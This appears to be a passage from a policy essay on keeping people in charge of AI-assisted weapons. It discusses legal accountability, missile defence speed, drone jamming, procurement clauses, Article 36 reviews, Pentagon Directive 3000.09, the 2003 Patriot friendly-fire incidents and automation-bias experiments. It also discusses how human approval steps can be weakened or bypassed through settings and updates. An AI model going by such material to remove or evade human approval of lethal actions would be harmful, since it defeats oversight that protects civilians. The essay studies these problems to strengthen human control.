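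People also need to find out when the software has been wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. It linked AI explanations to better teamwork when participants also learned the right answers, and to worse teamwork when they did not. The battery's crew may never learn what a munition hit, particularly if software also assesses the result. Somebody would have to look at the wreckage, or at least at images of it, and tell them.

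No experiment in this literature shows how well a crew applies the law under fire. The US Air Force's 2025 DASH trials came closer to military work by comparing planning by people alone with planning by people and machines together. Planning involves both drawing up options and choosing between them. In the 2024 analysis, the losses were in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of answers, while tasks where they created something showed a small gain that could have been due to chance. That is some reason to let software draft plans freely and to be more careful about how a commander picks one. Measuring how fast a team produces options does not test how well it chooses between them.

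### Responsibility, dignity and escalation

Better software alone would not answer the remaining arguments for augmentation. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, argues that autonomous weapons leave nobody properly accountable, because programmers cannot predict how a system that keeps learning will behave, commanders do not understand how it works, and manufacturers may know little about where armies will use it. Schmitt and Thurnher, however, argue that a person always decides how to program the weapon and when to launch it. In their view, if an operator sends a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters into an area where the two mix, the operator and any commander who ordered it have both committed a war crime.

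That deals with recklessness but not with honest accidents. Suppose the battery's software has passed its tests, the commander draws a sensible box, and a munition under Free destroys a milk lorry. The state must still answer for it, but perhaps no individual has committed a crime. The same may be true under Approve if the commander studied the image and honestly mistook the lorry for a launcher. But under Approve, somebody can explain why the lorry looked like a target, and superiors can retrain or remove that person. This works only if the commander had a real chance to refuse, because otherwise the commander is just blamed for the software's mistake.

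The argument from dignity is that nobody should die for matching a pattern when no person has considered whether to kill them. According to Trabucco and Heller, this is the main objection of Stop Killer Robots, and many scholars who want a ban think it is stronger than the legal objection because technical progress cannot refute it. Blanchard quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres calling the targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed".

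Trabucco and Heller answer that if machines came to follow the law better than soldiers, banning them would mean preferring more deaths to fewer just because humans did the killing. They add that the dignity argument must assume that machines will never be better. It doesn't have to, because somebody can believe that a machine would make fewer mistakes and still object to it, just as people object to torture without first working out whether it saves lives. But anyone who holds this view should admit that it could lead to more deaths, including civilian ones.

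A harder problem for the argument is that soldiers using ordinary weapons hardly give more thought to the people they kill. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the people in it. The gunner does decide to attack that trench, but a commander who draws a box also makes a decision. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that pick out individual people, and much weaker against those that look for radars or missiles. Tanks fall in between because they have crews. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger or whose target profiles represent people. It would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, including tanks. Under these rules a machine could kill a tank's crew without anyone having chosen that tank, so the rules reduce the risk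 of unlawful strikes more than they protect soldiers' dignity.

The ICRC (2021) also listed conflict escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons. Suppose the battery guards a border under Free, and a neighbour's launcher strays into the box during an exercise. A munition destroys the launcher. If the neighbour's weapons respond automatically, the two countries could exchange several strikes before any official knows why. Under Approve, the commander might have heard about the exercise, or might have hesitated. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

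Schmitt and Thurnher warn of the opposite danger, that a force which waits for people will always react more slowly than its enemy and lose the initiative. People can also escalate out of fear or anger, and a government may find it easier to ignore the loss of a drone than the death of a pilot. One officer's good judgement does not show how people usually behave, so it is uncertain how much human restraint helps. The case for requiring a human decision is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible and a few minutes' delay would do little harm.

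### Speed

Waiting for a human decision does the most harm in missile defence. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 15 kilometres away, the missile will arrive in 50 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in less than 17 seconds at 900 metres a second. If ten of the slower missiles arrive together, a single operator has five seconds for each, minus the time the gun needs.

Navies long ago accepted handing over a task when a person could add very little in the five seconds available. The Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980 and which more than twenty countries have adopted, searches, tracks, fires and checks the result without an operator's input during the engagement, as Sari describes. The ICRC acknowledges that armed forces have used such defences for years, usually where there are no civilians and with a supervisor who can intervene. The supervisor is most useful before an engagement,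 when deciding when to switch the gun on and which direction it should cover, and checking whether an airliner is due. By the definitions used here, this is still replacement, because the system decides on each engagement.

Some officials draw a much broader conclusion. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports from a conference on military AI in Spain that Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, called the human-in-the-loop rule outdated and said it no longer holds even for conventional weapons. He may be right about existing arsenals, but the case of a gun that must fire within seconds is little guide to a strike on a parked vehicle, where there is usually more time to decide.

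A crew has time to check a target if the check and the weapon's flight together take less time than the target stays in place. If a munition needs two minutes to reach a launcher, the battery has time for its three-minute check when the launcher stays put for ten minutes, but not when it moves after four. More operators would shorten the queue but not the check. If there isn't time, the army could launch the munition during the check, accept that some launchers will escape, or hand over the decision. Speed is a good reason to hand over the decision only if the first two options fail and the target is dangerous enough.

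### Jamming and shortages of people

In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher cited jamming and the risk of an enemy breaking into the data link as reasons for autonomy. Since then, jamming in Ukraine has pushed drone makers to automate guidance in the last stretch of flight. The pilot picks a target while the link still works, and software then tracks the target and steers the drone towards it.

The pilot chose the target, so a human is in the loop, as with a homing missile, but nobody can call off the strike once the link fails. At 30 metres a second, a drone covers its last 600 metres in 20 seconds. A bus could arrive in that time, but it is far more likely to arrive during the two hours when the battery's munitions can search under Free. Jamming justifies a short period without control much more easily than a long search, especially if the crew can see the surroundings just before the link fails.

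Reports from Ukraine do not always make clear which of these is happening. Early in the war, Trabucco and Heller described Russia's Lancet drone, which can circle an area and attack a preselected target without further human action. They also described Ukraine's Punisher, which can find targets with the help of a smaller reconnaissance drone. Ukraine used it against fixed sites such as fuel stores. Crews normally supervised both drones, and it was unclear whether either side had ever used its drone fully autonomously.

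Even under jamming, an army can sometimes avoid losing a drone without letting it choose its own target. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the cable limits where they can go. A drone that loses its link can return home or crash harmlessly, but its mission fails. A weapon without a link is still open to interference. The ICRC warns that an enemy can deceive its sensors, and with the link off, no operator is watching who might notice.

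Armies that are short of soldiers have another reason to automate. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate that operating one Predator drone took at least 55 people. Most of them were not choosing targets. If software flies the aircraft and watches the video, an army can save most of that labour and still have one person approve each strike, as long as targets do not arrive faster than that person can consider them.

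### Choosing task by task

Keeping the decision with a person matters most when that person has time to look, can learn something the software doesn't know, and can prevent an irreversible mistake. All three conditions usually hold for attacks on people, but hardly any hold for a gun that shoots down missiles.

They hold most clearly for nuclear weapons. Denise Garcia, a member of an international commission on military AI whom Ermert quotes, wants states to outlaw the use of AI in decisions to launch them. That goes further than keeping a person in charge, since it could also exclude software that only advises. The argument for an automatic launch is that it would deter a surprise attack, because killing a country's leaders would no longer prevent retaliation. But a false alarm could then start a nuclear war with nobody able to question the alarm. The United States and China have both said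 that people should keep control of the decision to launch.

| Task | For keeping the decision with people | For handing it over | Better choice on present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against missiles | A supervisor can hold fire for an airliner or a fault. The ICRC wants effective supervision. | Missiles arrive within seconds. Sari accepts full delegation where a human check would defeat the purpose and the machine verifies well enough. | Hand over each engagement. People decide when and where to switch the system on, and can stop it. |
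| Strikes on military objects | Vehicles and buildings can change status. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. | Jamming, speed and staff shortages. Schmitt and Thurnher think limits set in advance can make such strikes lawful. | A person selects each target while time and the link allow. Software can steer the last stretch. |
| Attacks on people | Status can change in a moment, and dignity is at stake. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. | Soldiers make deadly mistakes. Trabucco and Heller think machines may come to follow the law better in some situations. | A person decides, with software as an adviser. |
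| Planning | Commanders know the aim and answer for the result. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work. | Software can draft options quickly, a benefit that armed forces are testing. | Software drafts and people choose. |
| Nuclear use | A mistake would be irreversible. Garcia, whom Ermert quotes, wants AI kept out of the decision entirely. | In deterrence theory, automatic retaliation would discourage a surprise attack. | People decide. |

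## Requiring the human role at the start of development

An army that wants a person to select each target has to buy a weapon that allows it. The person needs a picture of the target, a link to the munition and enough time to look, and engineers decide most of this years before anyone fires the weapon. Advocates of an early mandate therefore want governments to specify the human role before a design exists, just as they specify range and weight.

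GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) argues that developers should deal with legal and ethical duties from the earliest stage, because the people who eventually use a system can rarely repair its flaws. GC REAIM, a global commission on military AI that the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023, calls this "responsibility by design". In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) similarly argue that an army that leaves measures to meet these duties out of its purchasing requirements may struggle to "retrofit" them.

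### What is expensive to change later

Suppose the battery's vehicle has three seats, one for the commander and two for operators. At 40 candidates an hour, the operators can just manage three minutes for each. Then a software upgrade raises the rate to 80 an hour. Checking them all would now take four operators, but the vehicle has seats for only two. The army could buy bigger vehicles, set the software to show only half its candidates, or cut each check to 90 seconds. Cutting the check costs nothing and requires no one's permission, so it is the most likely outcome unless the requirements specify three minutes per candidate.

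Communications are just as hard to change. A radio that can carry a label and a set of coordinates may be too slow for video, so the commander can approve a strike but cannot check it. A better radio adds weight to the munition and drains its battery, and engineers then have to repeat the flight tests. A new screen is cheaper, but crews that are already trained have to learn it.

The other reason for starting early is political. An army that has built its plans around a weapon has something to lose from limits on it. In 1997 the United States stayed out of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines after other states refused it an exception for the mines that defended South Korea. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones, is wary of rules that might slow it down. Goussac and Boulanin cite a 2024 paper in which Ukraine's digital ministry said it did not intend to propose any regulation of AI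 in defence. A country under invasion might resist such rules even if it had no drones yet, so Ukraine's case is weak evidence that dependence causes resistance. But limits agreed before a weapon exists at least don't require any unit to give it up.

### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the main difficulty with early rules in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma. Advocates of an early mandate tend to focus on the difficulty of making changes late rather than the difficulty of predicting harm early.

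An official writing requirements for a drone in 2015 might have demanded an unbroken radio link to the pilot, to keep a person in charge until impact. Jamming in Ukraine would have made that drone nearly useless, and the official would probably not have thought of using a fibre-optic cable instead.

One reply is to specify the decision but not the equipment. A rule such as "No munition attacks a target that a person has not selected" allows the person to select the target by radio, by cable or before launch. This answers most of the objection, but numbers such as the three minutes remain guesses until crews have tried them. A government can mark those numbers as provisional and settle them after the first trials.

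Another reason to require the human role early is that an unneeded approval step is easier to remove than a missing one is to add. Engineers can remove a step with a software change, whereas adding one later may require radios and seats. Collingridge favoured choices that people can easily reverse. When in doubt, it therefore makes sense to build the human role in, although the army may end up paying for radios it didn't need.

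Definitions can also become outdated. Tan expects that autonomy may move from individual weapons into the networks that connect them, which a rule about "weapon systems" might not cover. Regular revision helps, but every revision is also an opportunity to loosen the rule. A contract for one battery is less likely to become outdated because it describes what that battery must do and expires with it.

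Defenders of a purchasing rule are weakest in answering the objection about rivals, because the rule binds only the army that adopts it. They can say that a human check has little disadvantage when there is time to make one, and that a weapon that hits civilian vehicles such as milk lorries wastes munitions. Neither point will persuade a general if an enemy is winning the war with faster weapons. Only an agreement that the enemy also observes would answer this objection.

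The last objection is that an update can remove the human role, since only a software setting separates Approve from Free. A contract can forbid the supplier to enable Free, and engineers can route the approval through a physical circuit that software cannot bypass. These measures would stop a supplier or an impatient unit from making the change quietly, but the government could still amend its own contract and order a different circuit. That would take longer than changing a setting, and more people would know about it.

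### From concept to update

Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical military purchase into six phases, while GC REAIM uses an engineering standards body's list of nine stages. Both accept that the stages of an AI project overlap and repeat. The table follows the battery through eight steps.

| Stage | What the requirement would state | Document that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | A person selects each target, and the army explains why it needs AI for this task | Signed statement of need, including the options without AI that the army considered |
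| Requirement | The minimum picture, time and crew for each decision, at the busiest expected rate | Specification with a number and a test for each item |
| Contract | The supplier builds this, proves that it works and hands over the evidence | Signed clauses and an acceptance plan |
| Design | No munition can attack without the commander's signal | Design record listing every path to an attack and what blocks it |
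| Legal review | The settings, places and types of target for which use would be lawful | Lawyer's written opinion, with conditions |
| Testing | Munitions hold off when the crew does nothing, and crews can reject wrong targets | Report and raw logs from testers who do not work for the supplier |
| Fielding | Only trained crews use the battery, and only in approved settings | Fielding approval, training records and standing orders |
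| Update | Any change that affects selection or approval goes back to testing, and to the lawyers if it alters what they reviewed | Change log and new test report |

An army's published principles on AI may not cover the human role, even if the army assumes at the concept stage that they do. Goussac and Boulanin compared nine policy documents from 2019 to 2025, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and ranked seven principles by how often they appeared. Reliability and safety ranked near the top, and the human role ranked last. An army that copied its principles into a specification might get a weapon that is dependable and well documented but whose decisions nobody has to approve.

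Every document in the right-hand column can also be false or empty. Goussac and Boulanin insist that a buyer needs its own capacity to test a supplier's claims, or access to outside evaluators it trusts. In November 2025, the British defence ministry began piloting the AI Model Arena, which measures AI models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability and security. A benchmark like this could show how often the battery's software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, but not whether the commander would notice the error.

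GC REAIM recommends keeping an audit trail through all the stages to record the points at which people can intervene, the model's settings, the training data and each software patch. After a strike on the wrong vehicle, investigators could establish which version of the software the munition was running and who had approved it. The commission also wants armies to map who is responsible for what at each stage, because when many people contribute to a project, everyone can easily assume that somebody else checked the approval step.

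In Ukraine, a buyer can skip some of the stages. Through Brave1, a state programme that began in 2023, military units can order directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. A unit that buys a finished drone does not write a specification, so the state has to make any requirement for human decision a condition of entering the catalogue. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but Goussac and Boulanin found few public details of how it works.

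### A contract clause that a weapon can fail

Suppose the battery's contract contains this invented clause:

> The system shall provide appropriate human oversight of engagements.

All three settings could pass. Under Free, the supplier would say the commander oversees the engagements by drawing the box. A testable version for a battery that should have only Approve might read as follows.

> 1. A munition shall attack only a target the commander has individually confirmed.
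> 2. Before the commander can confirm, the screen shall show live video of the target and everything within 100 metres of it for at least 20 seconds.
> 3. A confirmation shall lapse after three minutes, or immediately if the munition loses track of the target.
> 4. If the commander does nothing, or the link fails before confirmation, the munition shall keep circling and then come down in an area the crew chose before launch.
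> 5. The supplier shall demonstrate points 1 to 4 in 300 trials designed by the army, including trials with an idle crew, a cut link and a lost target. A single attack without a valid confirmation is a failure.
> 6. The supplier shall not deliver software that enables Veto or Free unless the army has amended this contract and completed a new legal review.

If the battery completes 300 trials without an unconfirmed attack, the army can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of such attacks is below 1 in 100. At a rate of 1 in 100, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean trials. The army can run most of these on the ground or in simulation, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. A rate of 1 in 100 is not very reassuring for so serious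 a failure, which is why the design record matters. Engineers who can point to a physical circuit that blocks every unconfirmed attack offer better evidence than any practical number of trials.

This clause guarantees that the commander has video to look at and that no strike goes ahead if the commander does not respond. But even this clause does not guarantee good decisions, since a tired commander can look at 20 seconds of video without taking any of it in.

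Suppliers need to know about such terms early enough to price them and design for them. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish what they expect, including acceptable error rates and test procedures, and that contracts require suppliers to share the documents lawyers need. Companies may object that these documents reveal trade secrets. Some companies also set their own terms. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons.

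### What a legal review can catch

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

The protocol does not define "new", so it is unclear whether the battery becomes a new weapon when an update changes how its software recognises launchers. It also does not define "weapons, means and methods of warfare", so a decision-support system that only ranks targets might escape review. Goussac and Boulanin write that the frequent changes typical of AI fit badly with a review that lawyers expect to do once. GC REAIM recommends repeating the checks after significant updates and continuing legal audits after deployment. The CCW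 drafts also treat review as continuing throughout a weapon's life.

The more basic limitation is that lawyers review whether an army can use a weapon lawfully, not whether a person makes the decisions. A lawyer who agrees with Schmitt and Thurnher that removing the operator is not in itself unlawful could clear the battery's Free setting for use in an empty desert. The review would have worked properly and still allowed the weapon to replace the operator. A state that wants AI to assist operators instead of replacing them has to say so in its requirements. Its lawyers can then check the weapon against that policy as well as the law.

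Conditions in the lawyer's opinion are useful only if the crew knows about them. If the lawyer approves Free mode only for deserts, the battery's standing orders should include that limit, and the software could block Free mode when the box on the map includes a town.

### The Pentagon's two reviews

Directive 3000.09, which distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons, also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They consider whether the design will let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement, whether there is a plan for testing it, and what a preliminary legal review found. For the second approval, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment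 replaces the research official. By then the weapon must have passed realistic tests, and the legal review must be complete.

The directive also requires new tests for changes made after the first operational tests, to make sure that the changes have not weakened the safety features. If a change to the algorithms, targets or intended surroundings is big enough, the weapon needs a new senior review.

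Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. If the battery's makers intend it only for Approve, it needs neither senior review. This gives a programme manager in a hurry a reason to describe a weapon as semi-autonomous and add the other settings later. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, for urgent military need. These rules are department policy, which the secretary can change without a vote in Congress.

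The presidential memorandum of June 2026, part of a push to speed up military AI, requires the directive to be updated within 90 days. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported the push on 8 June, so the deadline fell in early September at the latest. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a dispatch from the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays a Washington Post report.

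According to the dispatch, several provisions of the 2023 directive, including some on human judgement, resemble passages that American and Russian diplomats had just pushed to delete from the draft text in Geneva. The Pentagon may still keep them, because a government can reject an international rule and keep the same rule at home, where it can grant itself waivers. But if the revision removed the first review and kept only the second, senior officials would not consider the human role until the seats, radios and screens had been paid for.

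### Buying faster

The Pentagon is reorganising how it buys such weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to address a purchasing system that lags behind technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) obtained a memo under which officials are to discuss the command's purchasing powers with Congress by 31 December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command in initial operation by 1 October. If Congress passes no legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

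Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November that new guidance is also meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Shooting down drones is one of the easier tasks to hand over to machines, provided the drones carry nobody. Pentagon procedures for writing software with the help of AI have been in force since 8 September, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. If programmers produce updates faster, testers will have more of them to check.

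Militaries have good reasons to want faster purchasing. The US Air Force's F-35 programme began in the mid-1990s and delivered its first aircraft in 2011. Executives from Palantir and the drone maker Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies develop products in weeks or months. In Ukraine, an advantage can disappear within months as the enemy adapts. Fast purchasing can also help the human role, because a crew that finds a screen confusing may get a better one next month instead of in five years.

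Fast purchasing can also leave out the human role. Britain's purchasing model, adopted in 2024, sets limits of five years for equipment and three for digital programmes. It aims to field a minimum version quickly and improve it later. If the battery's minimum version has Free but no video link, the army will have to retrofit the approval step while crews are already using the weapon without it. The first version has to include approval, even if the software that proposes targets is still crude.

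The Pentagon's experience doesn't yet show whether early review still works on a tight schedule. Its Replicator initiative, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and officials said it followed Directive 3000.09. Goussac and Boulanin could not tell from public documents how the reviews worked at that pace. The new command's timetable raises the same question, and the ongoing revision of the rules adds to the difficulty.

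### The ban on blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, the CCW's fourth, is the best precedent for acting before a weapon is in use. Sweden had pressed for a ban since the 1980s, and the ICRC had brought together experts to establish what such lasers would do to people's eyes. By 1995 the US Army had developed a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese state company was offering a portable one for sale. The United States dropped its opposition to a ban in September. The CCW's parties adopted the protocol in October, and the army cancelled its rifle laser.

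The protocol is narrow. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but not their development or production, and it provides for no inspections. Armies can still use the lasers they rely on to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can also damage eyes, as long as they take feasible precautions. Blinding lasers have not become an ordinary weapon of war since the protocol was adopted. The ban probably helped, but armies also had other ways to disable an enemy and gave up little by accepting it.

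Autonomy is worth much more to armies, and missile-defence guns have had it for decades, so it is far too late to act before deployment there. The precedent fits better where armies would lose less by giving up autonomy. The closest parallel is the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it covers one specific use and would not affect missile defence.

Software also makes the protocol's test harder to apply. A laser weapon's power and optics reveal a good deal about what its makers designed it to do, and doctors can examine its victims' eyes. The battery's hardware doesn't show which setting its makers intended, and a launcher destroyed under Approve looks the same as one destroyed under Free.

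## Designing and testing a human role that works in practice

Even if the battery's contract requires a confirmation before every strike, the commander might still approve a strike on a milk lorry. To refuse it reliably, the crew needs enough time, information independent of the software's conclusion, a sense of when the software fails, and the authority to refuse. The munition also has to do something safe if the link fails. An army can design for each of these needs and test whether the design meets it.

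| What the crew needs | Design choice | Test that would expose its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Limit the candidates shown per hour, based on how long real crews take to check one | Run the busiest expected hour and compare the errors caught with those in a quiet hour |
| Independent information | Show live video and a source that the software didn't use, and ask for the operator's own label before revealing the software's | Give the software a wrong label or an old map and count how many operators notice |
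| Understanding of the software's limits | Train on cases where it fails, and mark conditions in which nobody has tested it | Ask operators to predict which of 50 images the software will get wrong |
| Authority to refuse | Make refusing as quick as approving, with no extra form to fill in | Have a superior press for speed while wrong targets appear, and count the refusals |
| Safe default | Without a link, the munition circles and then comes down in an area chosen before launch | Cut, delay and freeze the link at every stage of the flight |

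### Planting errors

Testers can measure how many mistakes a crew catches by planting some. Airport security already does this with software that inserts pictures of guns and knives into X-ray images of real bags, and the screeners learn afterwards whether they spotted them. The battery's testers could label 50 lorries as launchers, mix them with real launchers over several exercises and count how many of the lorries the crew refuses. If it refuses 40, its catch rate is 80 percent, although with only 50 trials the true rate could be anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths.

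Testers also have to count the real launchers the crew refuses, because a crew that refused everything would catch every error. The tests need to include several kinds of error as well. A mislabelled lorry tests whether anyone looks at the video. A real launcher beside a building that has become a school tests whether anyone checks the building's current use. A family that the software hasn't marked tests whether anyone looks at the parts of the picture the software ignored.

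Planting errors is riskier during a war than in an exercise. Approving a fake must never release a munition, and a crew that mistakes a real launcher for a fake may let it escape. Fakes also take time to check. These problems matter little in an exercise, but crews look harder when they expect a test, so they probably catch a larger share of the fakes than they would in combat.

The army should start these tests while it can still change the design. Hawley, an Army psychologist, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the US military usually leaves serious evaluation until a system is nearly finished, when there is rarely time or money to redesign it. He thinks designers often have to find out by trial and error, with prototypes and experienced users, whether people and automation work well together. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that certification should reveal design choices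 before the government awards a contract. The battery's first tests would need only a mock-up of the screen and a few trained operators.

### Forty candidates an hour

So far the battery's two operators have had three minutes per candidate, because 40 candidates arrive each hour. Suppose trials show that a proper check takes four minutes. Checking all 40 would then take 160 operator-minutes, but two operators have only 120 in an hour. They would have to either check 30 candidates properly and postpone the other ten, or rush the checks.

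Now suppose an upgrade triples the number of candidates to 120 an hour. If the two operators review them all, they have one minute for each. Assume also, for illustration, that 10 percent of the candidates are wrong, and that operators catch 80 percent of the errors when they spend four minutes on each candidate but only 30 percent when they spend one.

| | 40 candidates, enough staff | 120 candidates, two operators | 120 candidates, enough staff | 30 candidates shown, two operators |
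|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per candidate | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Operators | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong candidates per hour | 4 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Share caught | 80% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong targets passed per hour | 0.8 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

With the faster software, 8.4 wrong targets an hour get past the operators instead of 0.8, more than ten times as many. The software is no less accurate than before, but the operators have three times as many errors to catch and are 3.5 times as likely to miss each one.

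The battery has only 12 munitions, so it can't attack everything the operators pass. If they never refuse a real launcher and the commander picks 12 targets at random from those they pass, on average about 0.3 of the 12 strikes would hit the wrong target with full review, and about 0.9 with the faster software. The battery gains very little from the faster software, because it already had more candidates than munitions. An army with thousands of munitions would gain more from the extra candidates, but would also make more wrong strikes.

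Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list information overload first among ten problems facing people who supervise networked military systems. Showing the operators only 30 candidates requires no extra resources and keeps errors down, but someone has to decide which 30. If the software picks the ones it is most confident about, the operators will see its confident mistakes first. They would still catch most of those if they had their four minutes and didn't treat the software's confidence as proof.

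These results depend heavily on the two catch rates, which an army can measure by planting errors. If operators caught 75 percent of errors in one minute, the faster software would let through only three wrong targets an hour, and the case for more staff would be much weaker.

### Twelve seconds to stop a strike

Under Veto, the operators had 15 seconds to cancel a strike. Suppose faster munitions shrink this override window to 12 seconds, and the link delay totals one second, counting the warning's trip to the screen and the cancel order's trip back. The operator takes three seconds to notice the warning, six to understand the picture and one to press the button. With the link delay, that adds up to 11 seconds, which leaves one second to spare.

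If two warnings arrive together, the operator can't handle both in time. Understanding the second picture and pressing the button would take another seven seconds, so the second cancel order would arrive 18 seconds after the warning. That is six seconds too late, and it would have missed even the original 15-second window. The other operator could take the second warning, but neither could handle a third in time.

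Warnings that arrive close together also cause this problem. On these assumptions, an operator who handles every warning alone needs at least nine seconds between one and the next. If warnings come at random at 40 an hour, about one in ten follows the previous one too closely. At 120 an hour, about one in four does.

The one spare second is also an average. If the total time averages 11 seconds with a standard deviation of two seconds, about 31 percent of cancel orders would arrive too late even when there is only one warning. Testers should therefore time the whole sequence with tired crews who are busy with something else, and report how often they miss the deadline instead of their average time.

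The chair of the Geneva talks asked in April 2026 for weapons that people can deactivate "in a timely manner". According to JURIST, commentators have suggested wordings ranging from "sufficient time for deliberation" to the ability to intervene "at any point in time". An engineer can test whether a weapon allows sufficient time for deliberation once somebody has stated what the operator must deliberate about. Any munition that nobody can recall in its last seconds would fail the second standard.

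### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system has two modes that resemble Approve and Veto. In semi-automatic mode, it doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, learned from one of its engineers that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a warhead, but Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly.

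When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for step-by-step human control. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was confident in the system after the war. It then cut training and used less experienced crews. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble, but it had no effect.

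During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units fired in 11 engagements and hit friendly aircraft in two of them, killing three airmen. In the first incident, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

After that, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, making the launchers ready was enough to trigger a launch. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead.

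The commanders had added a human step, but the officer didn't know, or had forgotten, that completing it would launch a missile. An army could find this fault in a simulator by showing crews a false track and asking them to prepare without firing. According to Hawley, some of the same kinds of incident had already happened in prewar tests. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews in both incidents had followed their training.

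The general in charge of air defence asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also complained of "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Hawley doubts that anyone can stay vigilant for that long, and concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Officials said people kept "positive human control", but this sometimes meant little more than somebody sitting at the console.

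*Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes the Patriot accidents to software contractors working too far from the soldiers who would use their product. On this account, a better culture in the Army would not have prevented them. The two explanations overlap, because Hawley also criticises the way the military develops systems. But his implies that the battery's army should spend its money on long training with difficult cases, while the rival explanation implies that it should let operators try out early versions of the software and demand changes. Two incidents are too few to show which explanation is right, and an army could reasonably do both.

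A screen's layout can mislead even well-trained people. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which examines pilots and compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system, recommends consistent design, especially for systems that will be upgraded. If an update to the battery's software moved the refuse button to where the approve button used to be, the army would need to retrain the operators and rerun the planted-error tests.

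In response to the 2003 incidents, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's output, but by 2017 it had not made their training much longer.

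### What experiments have found

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Most experiments measure the first error. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Each person completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer each. In most of those ten rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation, which could be right or wrong, came from either an AI or a human analyst, with a note on whether that source had finished testing.

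People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among those who knew a little more, and fell to 16 percent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. One afternoon of instruction might therefore make an army's operators trust AI more without making them more careful. But the differences are only a few percentage points, and switching wasn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

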